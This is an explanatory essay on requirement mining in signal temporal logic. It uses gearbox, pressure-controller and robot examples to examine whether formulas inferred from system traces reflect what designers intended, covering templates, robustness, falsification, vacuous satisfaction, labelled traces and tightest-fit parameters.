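# Whether temporal logic requirements mined from traces capture what the designer intended

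## What requirement mining produces, and why intent is in question

Requirement mining computes a formal statement about a system from recordings of its behavior. Computer scientists first applied it to programs and circuits, and since the early 2010s engineers have also applied it to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process such as an engine or a gearbox. The engineer supplies the recordings and, usually, a formula with some of its numbers left blank. The formula is written in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. An algorithm then fills in the blanks so that the recordings satisfy the formula. Researchers call the result a requirement or a specification, which suggests that somebody wanted what it describes, although the algorithm worked from what the system did.

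Requirement mining is in demand because formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a system satisfies a property, cannot start until someone has stated that property. Neider and Roy (2025), in their survey of mining methods, *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, call the shortage of such statements a major bottleneck. People write them by hand, which is tedious and error-prone.

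### Why industry wanted it

Jin, Donzé and colleagues brought the technique to car engines and gearboxes in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, a 2013 conference paper, and published a longer journal version under the same title in 2015. By then two of the four authors worked at Toyota's technical center.

Car designers typically write a model of the physical parts (the "plant"), attach a controller to it, and simulate the two together as a closed-loop model. They then look at the signals and judge whether the design is good enough. The requirements that Jin and colleagues had met in the industry included "better fuel-efficiency", "signal should eventually settle" and "resistance to turbulence". No tool can check a simulation against requirements this vague, which lack details such as a baseline for fuel efficiency, or a value and a deadline for settling. Jin and colleagues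 report that control designers in practice compared the plots with informal requirements in plain language, or relied on their own expertise.

Engineers often refine legacy controller code for years without written requirements, and eventually few people other than the original developers understand it. Maintainers could use a mined formula as documentation of what the code does and test later changes against it. A company that keeps the same controller as a block diagram, a prototype and production code could mine a formula from one version and check whether the others satisfy it.

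*On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) is still motivated by the same problem: engineers often have large stores of execution traces and logs but lack the formal specification that verification needs.

### A gearbox and a wish

Jin and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated car that has a four-speed automatic transmission. The model takes the throttle position (as a percentage) and the brake torque as inputs, and computes the vehicle speed, the engine speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and the gear. The controller changes gear at threshold speeds, which it looks up in a table using the current gear and the throttle. They say this is not a real industrial model, though it has the necessary mechanical components.

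The paper's example then assumes that the engine should never exceed 4500 rpm and the car should never exceed 120 mph. These limits are illustrative and are not any manufacturer's requirements. In a 30-second simulation, the model exceeds both limits.

To check a wish like this by machine, an engineer has to write it in a formal language. The one that Jin and colleagues use is signal temporal logic (STL), and it applies to traces. A trace is a recording of a system's signals over time, in this case the speed, rpm and gear that the simulator computed. The smallest STL statements are inequalities about a signal at one moment, such as speed ≤ 120. "And" and "not" combine them in the ordinary way, and three operators extend them over time:

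- "always", written $\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, is true if $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds ahead;
- "eventually", written $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, is true if $\varphi$ holds at some moment in that interval;
- "until", written $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$, is true if $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment in the interval and $\varphi_1$ holds all the way up to that moment.

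"Until" is the basic operator. "Eventually $\varphi$" is short for "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" is short for "not eventually not $\varphi$". An operator without an interval covers all time from zero onwards. The wish for the gearbox then becomes

$$\psi = \Box(\text{speed} \le 120)\;\wedge\;\Box(\text{RPM} \le 4500).$$

Because a simulation ends but "always" covers unlimited time, Jin and colleagues extend each trace by holding its last value forever, and assume that the simulation ran long enough to be meaningful.

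Engineers normally write temporal logic formulas themselves, based on what they want the system to do. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026) describes this process, with the system designer formalizing the requirements in STL. Mining instead starts from traces of the system's behavior and infers formulas from them.

### Robustness

A trace either satisfies an STL formula or violates it, but engineers also want to know by how much. Robustness is a number that measures this: positive if the trace satisfies the formula with room to spare, negative if it violates it. For speed ≤ 120 at a single moment, the robustness is 120 minus the speed. "Always" takes the lowest value over the interval, because one bad moment is enough to break the formula. Take an invented trace with five readings:

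| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (mph) | 0 | 48 | 83 | 112 | 104 |
| 120 − speed | 120 | 72 | 37 | 8 | 16 |

The robustness of "speed always at most 120" on this trace is 8, the smallest number in the bottom row. If the car had reached 126 mph at 15 seconds instead of 112, the robustness would be −6.

The other operators work similarly. "Eventually" takes the highest value instead of the lowest. For "the car reaches at least 80 mph within 10 seconds", the three readings in the interval give −80, −32 and 3, so the robustness is 3. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Until" compares two numbers at each moment in the interval, the robustness of $\varphi_2$ at that moment and the lowest robustness of $\varphi_1$ before it, and keeps the smaller. Its robustness is the largest of the values kept.

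The "and" in the gearbox formula awkwardly compares a margin in miles per hour with a margin in rpm. If the engine peaked at 4420 rpm on the trace above, the margins would be 8 mph and 80 rpm. The overall robustness would be 8, the smaller number, even though the engine would be proportionally closer to its limit than the car. Breach, the toolbox Jin and colleagues used to implement their method, can weight the parts of a formula to correct for such differences in scale.

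### Templates and the mining loop

Knowing that the gearbox violates the wish does not tell an engineer much about the gearbox. Having found the violation, Jin and colleagues ask something else: if the requirement does not hold, what does hold, and how narrowly does the controller miss? To find out, they take the numbers out of the formula and put parameters in their place:

$$\varphi(\pi_{\text{speed}}, \pi_{\text{rpm}}) = \Box(\text{speed} \le \pi_{\text{speed}})\;\wedge\;\Box(\text{RPM} \le \pi_{\text{rpm}}).$$

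This is a template, or parametric STL formula. A parameter can stand for a signal value, as both do here, or for a time. For example, the wish that a signal "should eventually settle" becomes the template "from time $\tau$ onwards the signal stays within $\pi$ of its target", where $\tau$ is a time and $\pi$ is a signal value. Assigning a number to every parameter gives an ordinary STL formula. With 120 and 4500, the gearbox template becomes the original wish.

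Many assignments will fit any given trace. On the five readings above, "speed always at most $\pi$" is true for 112, 120 and 500. Jin and colleagues don't want to learn that a car cannot exceed 500 mph, so they look for "tight" values, which the traces satisfy but would violate if the values were slightly stricter. The same problem arises in linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of STL without real-valued signals. Neider and Roy point out that the smallest formula in that logic that fits a set of good examples is "true", which every behaviour satisfies. A miner with only examples of what happened needs another rule for choosing among the formulas that fit. Choosing the strictest is sensible, but that rule comes from the algorithm's designers and contains no information about how fast anyone wanted the car to go.

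The mining loop starts from one or more traces, such as a simulation under ordinary inputs. A fitting routine finds tight parameter values that make the template true of every trace collected so far. A falsifier then searches for an input that makes the system violate the formula. For a car, it varies the throttle and brake, runs the simulation, computes the robustness and looks for inputs that push it below zero. If it finds one, the loop adds the new trace to the collection and fits the parameters again. Otherwise, the loop stops and returns the current formula. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that for systems of this kind no algorithm can decide in general whether a violating input exists, so a failed search does not prove that the system always satisfies the formula. They argue that a formula that survives extensive simulation is still useful and "likely to be close to the actual requirement".

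### Two uses of one word

According to the same passage, the search can be complete for certain simpler classes of system, and finding no counterexample would then mean that the strongest requirement had been identified. "The actual requirement" is therefore the strictest formula of the template's shape that the model satisfies. It is a fact about the model and would be the same even if the designers had wanted something quite different.

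In the introduction, Jin and colleagues define a requirement differently, as a mathematical expression of design goals or desirable design properties. By that definition, "at most 120 mph and 4500 rpm" is the requirement for the gearbox, and the gearbox fails it. The algorithm's output, with limits of 155.5 mph and 4857 rpm, is also called a requirement, and the gearbox meets it. Here, *intended requirement* means the condition that the designer wants the system to meet, whether or not anyone has written it down, and *mined formula* means the formula that the algorithm returns.

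Requirements engineers had words for this difference well before anyone mined STL. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, borrowed them from grammar. An optative description expresses a wish, and an indicative one expresses what is the case. In his lift example, it is optative that the doors should begin to open within half a second of a passenger pressing the button, and indicative that the car will rise a further 8 inches after the motor switches off. An engineer could write either timing statement in temporal logic, but the notation doesn't mark which kind it is, so somebody has to record separately which formulas are wishes. For Jackson, a requirement is always optative. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page, which collects definitions from another 1997 paper by Jackson and Pamela Zave, likewise defines a requirement as a property intended to express the customer's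 desires.

By this standard a mined formula is indicative, which is sometimes what an engineer needs. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) suggests mining to obtain statements about the physical environment in which a system will operate, which are cumbersome to guess by hand. Recordings are the right source for these statements because how the environment behaves is a matter of fact. The gearbox is different because its controller is what is being designed, and a formula mined from the closed loop describes the controller and the car together, including any mistakes the designers made.

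### Verification and validation

The difference matters in practice because engineers check two things. Verification checks whether a system meets a stated requirement, while validation checks whether the requirement, or the system, is what the people concerned want. In NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification shows that "the product was done right" and validation that "the right product was done". A product can pass verification and fail validation. Jackson describes systems whose software satisfied its specification but whose results were not what anyone intended, and he attributes such failures to errors in the requirements.

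Writers use "validation" in different senses, which can mislead a reader of the mining literature. Course slides from UC Irvine quote a 1984 definition by the software engineer Barry Boehm in which validation ensures "compliance with software requirements". Jin and colleagues similarly use the word to mean checking whether simulated behaviour matches a set of requirements. When they propose to "validate" future versions of a model against a mined formula, they mean what NASA calls verification.

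In a talk at a symposium of INCOSE, a systems engineering society, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) distinguish validating a product from validating its requirements, which means checking whether the requirements properly represent the customer's need. For a hand-written requirement, this means checking how well someone put a wish into words, but there may have been no wish behind a mined formula, at least none about its particular numbers.

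There is still some reason to expect mined formulas to match designers' intentions. Designers who dislike what they see in a simulation retune the controller and run it again. After years of this, somebody has seen and accepted much of the controller's behaviour, so a formula mined from it may reflect some of those judgements. But nobody looks at every behaviour, and the diesel engine controller in the same study had a bug that its designers had not expected. A mined formula could match the intended requirement, fall short of it or contradict it, and the notation would be the same in each case. What besides the traces is needed before a mined formula counts as evidence of what the designer intended?

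## What people supply: templates, input ranges and labels

Before mining starts, people choose which signals to record, which formula template to fit, which values each of its parameters may take and which inputs the system may receive. These choices depend on their view of good behaviour, so a mined formula can contain a good deal of intent that did not come from the traces.

### Templates from designers

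Jin and colleagues got most of their templates by talking to control designers, and the templates match measures that designers already used to judge a design. Several contain an "if ... then", written $A \Rightarrow B$, which is false only when $A$ holds and $B$ does not. Three of them matter here:

- Overshoot is how far a signal $y$ rises above its target: $\Box_{[t_1,t_2]}(y - y_{\text{ref}} < c)$.
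- Settling time is how long the signal takes, after a disturbance, to come within a tolerance $\delta$ of its target and stay there until the simulation ends at $T$: $\Box_{[0,T]}(\text{disturbance} \Rightarrow \Box_{[\eta,T]}(|y - y_{\text{ref}}| < \delta))$.
- Dwell time is how long a system that switches between modes, such as gears, stays in a mode after entering it. The template requires at least $\tau$ seconds.

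Suppose that at time 0 an engineer tells a controller to raise a pressure from 0 to 100 units, and the simulation produces this invented trace:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0 | 70 | 118 | 109 | 94 | 97 | 103 | 101 | 100 |
| Pressure − target | −100 | −30 | 18 | 9 | −6 | −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The tightest overshoot limit is 18 units, which the pressure reaches at 2 seconds. For settling, the change of target counts as the disturbance and the tolerance is 5 units. The pressure is 6 units off target at 4 seconds and at most 3 units off after that, so the tightest settling time is 5 seconds.

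Both formulas are true of the trace, but the trace doesn't show which one matters. An engineer who fears a burst pipe needs the overshoot limit, and one who wants a quick response needs the settling time. A sluggish controller that crept up to 100 from below would have no overshoot but might take 20 seconds to settle. People also choose the tolerance, which changes the settling time. With 10 units instead of 5, the same trace settles in 3 seconds, and with 2 units it takes 7.

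In the diesel engine study, the designers told Jin and colleagues that overshoot was important for the intake pressure and that an error within 10% of the signal's amplitude was tolerable. They also said that settling fast mattered more than settling close, and this preference determined the order in which the miner tightened the parameters.

The gearbox example shows how much a template can depend on knowledge of the machine. Jin and colleagues mined the dwell time in second gear and found that the gearbox could pass through it in less than 0.06 seconds while shifting up from first to third. They then used a variant of the template to look for equally brief visits to second gear that began and ended in the same gear, either first or third. They found none, and they call such sequences "definitely undesirable". All of these sequences include a brief time in second gear, but people who knew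 that rapid shifting gives a jerky ride judged some worse than others. The model has no output for passenger comfort, so the gear signal stands in for it.

A template chosen like this is evidence of what designers care about. A template taken from a library of common requirements, which Jin and colleagues expect to become available, is weaker evidence because it reflects what designers usually want. Neither kind of template specifies the acceptable amount, so the figure of 18 units for overshoot came from the controller.

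### Ranges and permissible inputs

The user also gives each parameter a range. The fitting routine first looks in that range for one value at which the trace satisfies the formula and one at which it violates it, and then searches between them. A range can reflect what an engineer wants. An engineer who allows settling times only up to 10 seconds has rejected slower controllers in advance, and if the signal takes longer to settle, the routine reports that no value fits. Ranges can also come from the data. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) computes its ranges from the highest and lowest values in the traces, so they add no information about what anyone wanted.

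Permissible inputs are easier to overlook. The falsifier in Jin and colleagues' loop does not try every possible input. The engineer writes a generator that produces inputs of a certain shape, for example a step whose height and timing can vary, and the search covers only those. In the diesel study the fuel injection rate made a single step and the engine speed stayed constant. The overshoot template for that study was

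$$\Box_{(c_1,T)}(x < \pi),$$

where $c_1$ is the time of the step and $x$ is the pressure signal. The formula contains no mention of a step or of a constant engine speed. Someone who finds it in a design document a year later could easily take it to cover ordinary driving, when the falsifier never varied the engine speed during a run.

Jin and colleagues describe requirements of the form "if the input has this profile, then the output behaves like this", which would prevent this misreading. They write step and pulse inputs in STL for the left-hand side. But they also allow the left-hand side to be "true", which puts no condition on the input. The restriction on inputs then exists only in the code that generated the simulations.

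Restricting the inputs is often right. Jin and colleagues mined requirements for a fuel controller only in its normal mode. Mohammadinejad and colleagues, who worked on a similar model, explain that it enters a power mode when the throttle angle passes a threshold, and that this mode allows a lower air-fuel ratio. A formula mined from both modes would have mixed their different requirements for that ratio.

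The mined gearbox limits also depend on the input range the engineer chose. The car reached them by accelerating constantly at full throttle. If the engineer had capped the throttle at half, the miner would probably have returned a lower top speed for the same car and controller.

### Formulas that are true because nothing happened

The settling-time template begins with "if a disturbance occurs". A trace without a disturbance never meets that condition, so the template is true for every value of $\eta$, including zero. Given only such traces, a miner that takes the strictest value that fits will return the smallest $\eta$ in the range. If the range starts at zero, the mined formula reads "after any disturbance, the signal is within tolerance immediately", even though the traces contain no disturbances.

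Computer scientists call this vacuous satisfaction, and they worried about it in hand-written formulas long before STL mining. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard example, "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement". If a modelling error prevents any request from occurring, the model still passes, which may hide a real problem. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) gives the same warning, with nearly the same formula, for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error.

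Mining makes it a bigger problem when a requirement holds only because the event it covers never occurs. If an engineer writes "settles within 5 seconds" and no disturbance occurs in testing, the requirement goes untested, but 5 seconds is still the limit the engineer wanted. If the formula is mined from those traces instead, the limit is determined only by where the search range began.

Jin and colleagues' fitting routine has a partial safeguard. If it finds no value in the range for which the trace violates the formula, it reports that the result may not be tight. This would happen here, but a range that is too narrow produces the same message, so the engineer would still have to work out the cause. The falsifier is a better safeguard because it needs only one input with a disturbance to refute a formula that requires instant settling. But the generator has to be able to produce disturbances,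 and an engineer who mines a fixed set of logs has no falsifier. Dokhanchi and colleagues offer a third option, an algorithm that identifies which traces satisfy a formula only vacuously. They built it for formulas that people write, but an engineer could also run it on a mined one.

Sometimes the template itself is empty. In an online survey, Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalize the statement that at some time in the first 30 seconds the speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One participant wrote

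$$\Diamond_{[0,30]}\big((v > 100) \Rightarrow \Box_{[0,20]}(v > 100)\big),$$

with "if ... then" where "and" belonged. Every possible trace satisfies this. If the speed is ever 100 or less in the first 30 seconds, the "if" fails at that moment and the formula is true. If it never is, the speed has stayed above 100 for 20 seconds from the start. With the 100 and the 20 left blank, the formula would make a plausible template, and any speed and any duration up to 30 seconds would fit any recording. The mined numbers would then describe neither the system nor anyone's wishes.

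### Labels in place of templates

Many newer miners work without a template. They take traces that someone has labelled acceptable or unacceptable and look for a formula that is true of the first group and false of the second. Saveri and Bortolussi (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data*, learn both the structure of an STL formula and its numbers from "regular" and "anomalous" recordings. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) uses the label +1 for signals that show desired behaviour and −1 for those that show the opposite. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* also starts from positive and negative traces, but users with domain knowledge can supply templates too.

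Labels show which traces someone objected to, information that plain recordings lack. The trivial formula "true" no longer fits, because it also holds for the bad traces. But a formula that separates the good traces from the bad ones may describe a difference that is not the reason for the labels.

Take an invented set of braking tests on a delivery robot. A tester labels a run unsafe if the robot comes within half a metre of an obstacle. As it happens, all the unsafe runs took place in cold weather:

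| Run | Label | Lowest air temperature (°C) | Smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 14 | 0.9 |
| 2 | safe | 17 | 0.7 |
| 3 | safe | 12 | 1.2 |
| 4 | unsafe | −3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | unsafe | 1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | unsafe | −6 | 0.4 |

"The gap is always at least 0.5 m" separates the groups perfectly. So does "the air temperature is always at least 5 °C". The two formulas are equally short, so a preference for short formulas doesn't decide between them. Saveri and Bortolussi choose the formula with the highest value of

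$$G = \frac{\text{mean robustness of good traces} - \text{mean robustness of bad traces}}{\text{spread among good traces} + \text{spread among bad traces}},$$

where the spreads are standard deviations. For the temperature formula this is about 17 / 4.9, or 3.5. For the gap formula it is about 0.63 / 0.29, or 2.2. The score favours the temperature formula, because the warm and cold days lie further apart, relative to their spread, than the wide and narrow gaps.

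An engineer who used the winning formula as a safety check would pass a collision in warm weather and fail a perfect stop in cold weather. The formula might still be a useful clue, for instance if cold weather reduces the tyres' grip, but it doesn't express the tester's requirement that the robot keep its distance. If nobody had recorded the temperature, the miner could not have produced this formula, which would have prevented the mistake but also removed the possible clue.

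Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested their learning method on heart recordings from a 67-year-old man, in which the two classes were two dates five days apart. Their program found an STL formula that separated the dates with 96% accuracy on held-out recordings. This is a reasonable test of a classifier. The formula has the same form as a mined requirement, but the labels it was learned from record only the date of each recording.

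*Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that moves between two ordinary regions, A and B, and a dangerous region, R. In the good trace, the robot visits A and then stays in B. In the bad trace, it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. One formula that separates the traces is "start in A, then stay in B forever", but it also forbids starting in B, which the developer had no objection to. The developer wanted a formula that ruled out getting stuck in R.

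More traces would help in that case, but Zhang and colleagues argue that they are not always enough. Their main example is a program in which two processes take turns using a shared resource. An existing miner can take a recording of a correct run and return a formula that only gives the first process's starting position. The process starts there in every run, so more recordings of correct runs cannot rule the formula out.

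Their solution is to let the analyst constrain the formula. The analyst asks for a formula that always holds, contains no further temporal operators, and mentions the two critical sections (the parts of the code that use the resource) as much as possible. The tool then returns "the two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time", which is what an analyst would hope to find. But the analyst had already told the tool to look for a permanent rule about critical sections, so only the "never both" had to come from the traces, and the constraints were in effect a more flexible template.

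Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) build such a structure into the miner in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*. It always returns formulas of the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system satisfies these guarantees", and the user has to specify which variables belong to the environment and which to the system. In the delivery robot example, the temperature condition would at least fit naturally among the assumptions.

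### Who labelled the traces

How well the labels reflect the designer's intent depends on who assigned them and by what standard. Saveri and Bortolussi describe their labels both as separating regular from anomalous behaviour and as showing whether the system complies with "some desired behaviour". These descriptions agree as long as faults are rare, but if a controller misbehaves every morning, someone who labels by what is usual will mark the fault as regular even though it isn't what the customer wanted.

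In many experiments, nobody judges the traces. To test their tool, Kouteili and colleagues generated 20 good and 20 bad traces from each of 120 existing specifications, so the labels came from formulas someone had already written. The tool found a separating formula for 98 of the 120. This is evidence that it can find a rule when there is one, but the experiment could not test whether the labels matched what anyone wanted. In *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026), by Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, the labels come from the rules of a simple game in which a player crosses a frozen lake. Reaching the goal is good and falling into a hole is bad. From two traces of each kind, the miner produced the rule that the player must never move upwards. The researchers could correct this by letting a player follow the mined rules, because the game immediately labelled each new fall as a failure. Engines and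 braking systems rarely come with a way to label new traces automatically.

Human labels raise a further difficulty. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study miners whose training traces come from calmer conditions than the system will meet in use. They assume that the labelling rule stays the same even though the traces change. They consider this natural because their labels record whether a trace satisfies an STL formula, which depends only on the trace.

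A person labeling runs may consider things that were not recorded. A test driver might accept hard braking when a child runs into the road but object to it when the road is empty. If the recording contains only speed and brake pressure, the two runs can look identical and have opposite labels. No formula over those signals can then match both labels, and the remedy is to record what the driver saw.

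### Stating the output and learning the input

Mohammadinejad and colleagues avoid much of this by having the user write the output requirement, $\varphi_{\text{out}}$, in STL. The program then learns an environment assumption, which is a formula $\varphi_{\text{in}}$ about the inputs such that the system's output satisfies $\varphi_{\text{out}}$ whenever its input satisfies $\varphi_{\text{in}}$.

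The program samples inputs within bounds the user provides, simulates the system on each and labels the input good if the output meets the requirement. The user can read and dispute that requirement, so the standard behind the labels is known. The program then looks for a formula that separates good inputs from bad ones. Finally, a falsifier tests the formula as in Jin and colleagues' loop, but here it looks for an input that the formula allows and that leads to a bad output.

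In one case study, Mohammadinejad and colleagues used an automatic transmission and the limits the designer wanted in the gearbox example, at most 120 mph and 4500 rpm. They kept these limits fixed, rather than mining looser ones, and asked how one would have to drive to meet them. From 600 throttle recordings, half of them held back for testing, their program learned that the throttle should stay below about 40.4 from 240 to 480 on the recording's time axis. The formula classified 98% of the test recordings correctly, so it is a good approximation but not a guarantee.

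In another test, Mohammadinejad and colleagues built an oscillator, so they knew the right answer. Its output stayed within the required bounds unless a second input fell below zero within 3 seconds of the first. The mined assumption required a gap of 5 seconds instead. It still classified every training and test trace correctly, and they suggest that their training data had no cases between 3 and 5 seconds. The falsifier could not have corrected this, because it looks for violations only among inputs that the assumption allows, and so cannot detect that an assumption is too strict.

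This error is on the safe side, since the extra 2 seconds exclude harmless inputs and let no harmful ones through. The 5 seconds could be identified as an error only because the intended output was written down. The method therefore needs someone who can write the output requirement, which many of the engineers who turned to mining could not do. It also leaves a decision to the designer, who asked for a car that stays below 120 mph and may not want one that does so only if the driver uses the throttle lightly.

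## What tightest-fit parameters certify

Mohammadinejad and colleagues could start from a written output requirement. Many engineers who mine a formula don't have one, so they have to take the formula's numbers from the traces, usually choosing the strictest that fit. For a template that sets an upper limit on a car's speed, this gives the highest speed the car reached in the traces, which may differ from the highest speed the designer would accept.

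### Tight values and how a miner finds them

Jin and colleagues define "tight" with a small tolerance δ for each parameter. A value is δ-tight if the traces satisfy the formula with that value, but would violate it after a change of at most δ in that parameter alone. Take the template $\Box(x \le \pi)$, "x always stays at or below π", and let $M$ be the largest value of $x$ in any of the traces. The formula is true exactly when $\pi \ge M$, so π is δ-tight when

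$$M \le \pi < M + \delta,$$

because only then can a step of at most δ take it below $M$. As δ shrinks, only $M$ is left. Mining this template therefore means finding the largest value on record.

The fitting routine finds the tightest limit by repeatedly halving the search range. For the five speed readings used earlier (0, 48, 83, 112 and 104 mph), suppose the range runs from 0 to 200 mph and δ is 1. The routine tries 100, which fails, then 150 and 125, which hold. After eight tries, it has found that 112.5 holds and 111.7 fails. This gap is smaller than δ, so it returns 112.5. Halving works because the template is monotonic, meaning that if it holds for one limit, it holds for every higher limit. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide for every template whether it is monotonic, but an automated solver confirmed that all their gearbox templates are.

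A miner that maximized robustness instead would always return the top of its range, giving a requirement that is true but useless. On the five readings, a limit of 120 mph has a robustness of 8, and a limit of 500 mph has a robustness of 388. Jin and colleagues would rather know that a car can go up to 100 mph but not 101.

A trace shows that the car can reach about 100 mph, but the claim that it cannot reach 101 depends on a falsifier having searched for a faster run without finding one. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos, 2015) builds its method on this difference. The method searches for parameter values at which a formula fails, and guarantees only those failures. One example, with a similar transmission model, looks for the time after which the engine speed stays at or below 4500 rpm for the rest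 of a 30-second run. The search returned 12.59 seconds, which means it had found a run that broke the limit at that time or later. A separate grid of 3,000 tests suggested violations as late as about 13.8 seconds, so the engine apparently can still exceed the limit after 12.59 seconds.

### From the highest value to the limit

Suppose the designer wants $x$ never to exceed a limit $b$, and the miner returns $m$. If we ignore δ, $m$ is the largest value of $x$ in the traces.

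If $m$ is greater than the intended limit $b$, at least one trace exceeded that limit, and the system has violated the intended requirement. If $m$ is at or below $b$, the traces satisfy the intended requirement, but they would also satisfy it with any other limit from $m$ upwards, because of the same monotonicity that makes the search fast. For example, recordings with a top reading of 112 mph are consistent with an intended limit of 112, 120 or 200 mph.

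The miner has no access to $b$, so it cannot determine which of these cases applies. Without an extra assumption, the traces put no constraint on $b$, which could be far below $m$. If we assume the system is correct, in the sense that it never does anything the designer would object to, then $b \ge m$, which gives a minimum for $b$ but no maximum. More simulation may raise $m$, and with it this minimum, but only up to the highest value the system can produce. If a car runs out of power at 130 mph, no amount of driving will show whether its designer would have accepted 140. Assuming correctness is also awkward, because engineers usually want a requirement in order to find out whether the system is correct.

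The inequality reverses for a minimum. If a correct system always keeps at least 5 metres from an obstacle, the intended minimum distance is at most 5 metres and could be only 1 metre.

Only a rejected trace can put an upper bound on $b$. If a customer accepts the run that peaked at 112 mph and rejects one that peaked at 131 as too fast, then $b$ is at least 112 and less than 131. The miner in *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* depends on both positive and negative traces to bound what it learns. Failures are hard to observe in safety-critical systems, so the paper proposes, as future work, to learn from positive traces alone by computing tight envelopes around them. An envelope would give the miner a definite number to return, but it would not narrow the range of limits that fit the positive traces.

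Engineers sometimes have good reason to expect $b$ to be close to $m$. If the designers fitted an electronic limiter at 120 mph, the traces will level off at about 120. Designers who tune a system for performance also tend to push it close to its limits. But the engineer has to know about the limiter or the tuning, because a car's speed also levels off when it runs out of power, and the two recordings can look similar.

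### The gearbox limits

In the gearbox example, someone did state the wish, so it is possible to compare the two numbers:

| | Wished limit | Mined limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 120 mph | 155.5 mph | 35.5 mph (30%) |
| Engine speed | 4500 rpm | 4857 rpm | 357 rpm (8%) |

Both mined limits are higher than the desired ones, so the car violates both desired limits. The mined limits also show how narrowly the controller misses, which is what Jin and colleagues asked. Knowing that the car goes 35.5 mph too fast helps an engineer decide what to fix more than knowing only that it fails.

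But that answer is the difference between two numbers, and the miner supplied only one. An engineer who receives the formula "speed below 155.5 mph and engine speed below 4857 rpm" without knowing what the designer wanted cannot tell that anything is wrong.

The mined limits are very stable. Jin and colleagues mined them four times, with the falsifier free to vary one to four aspects of the input, using 120 to 2,362 simulations. All four runs gave 155.5 mph and 4857 rpm. In the 2013 version, both of the falsifiers they used gave 155 mph and 4858 rpm. This agreement is good evidence about what the model can do, but it doesn't show that the requirement is right, because all the runs tested the same simulated car.

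The designer's desired limit was only an illustration, and other researchers have used different ones. Hoxha and colleagues use 120 km/h, about 75 mph. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the running example that the speed of an automatic transmission model must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, and then searches for a violation. Changing the limit affects whether the car passes, but not its top speed or what a miner would return.

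When a system breaks a limit, its designers can change the system or change the limit. Hoxha and colleagues mention the second option, writing that in many cases the design may stay as it is but "the guarantees provided should be updated". Updating the guarantee is sensible for a data sheet, where a buyer wants to know how fast the car really goes. But if the limit was 120 mph because the tyres could take no more, the car would still be dangerous after the document was corrected to 155.5 mph.

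### "Close to the actual requirement"

Jin and colleagues claim that a formula is "likely to be close to the actual requirement" if their falsifier cannot find a counterexample to it. They use "requirement" in two senses, and the claim needs checking in both.

If the requirement is the strictest formula that the model satisfies, the gearbox limits support the claim. The runs agree, and there is a physical reason to trust them, because the car reaches both limits by accelerating constantly at full throttle. "Likely" is still a judgement, since nobody knows how often the falsifier misses a violation. On the dwell-time template, the mined value depended heavily on how hard the falsifier searched. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues are similarly cautious in their survey of STL mining, which they describe as learning "likely system properties", a phrase that refers to the system and makes no claim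 about its designer.

If "the requirement" means what the designer wanted, the claim fails on the paper's own example, where the mined speed limit is 30% too high. A better falsifier would not have helped. If the first trace stayed below the intended 120 mph, the mined limit also started below 120, then rose each time the falsifier found a faster run, until it stopped at 155.5 mph. Once the limit had passed 120, each faster run moved it further from what the designer wanted.

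For a correct system, each faster run the search finds raises $m$ toward $b$, until $m$ reaches the system's maximum. How close it gets depends on how much margin the designers left, and a bridge designer and a racing engineer would leave very different amounts.

### One trace, several tight formulas

With two parameters, there may be no single tightest answer. Take the template "for the first τ seconds, the speed is at most π" and the five readings again. A longer time and a lower speed both make the formula stricter. These three versions are all true:

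- up to 5 seconds, at most 48 mph;
- up to 10 seconds, at most 83 mph;
- up to 20 seconds, at most 112 mph.

All of them fail if the speed limit is lowered, and the first two also fail if the time is extended to the next reading. The traces give no reason to prefer one over the others.

The result of Jin and colleagues' routine depends on the order in which the user lists the parameters. The routine starts from values that satisfy the formula and tightens one parameter at a time in that order. Suppose it starts from 0 seconds and 200 mph. If time comes first, it extends the time to 20 seconds and then lowers the speed to 112 mph. If speed comes first, it lowers the limit to 0 mph, which the car satisfies at the moment it sets off, and then cannot extend the time to the next reading. The resulting formula requires only that the car start from rest. In their 2013 paper, Jin and colleagues warn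 that different orderings "can give drastically different results".

The speed and engine limits of the previous example don't interact like this. Each has to cover the maximum of its own signal, whatever the other is. Another gearbox template does involve a trade-off:

$$\neg\big(\Diamond_{[0,\tau]}(\text{speed} > 100)\;\wedge\;\Box(\text{RPM} < \pi)\big).$$

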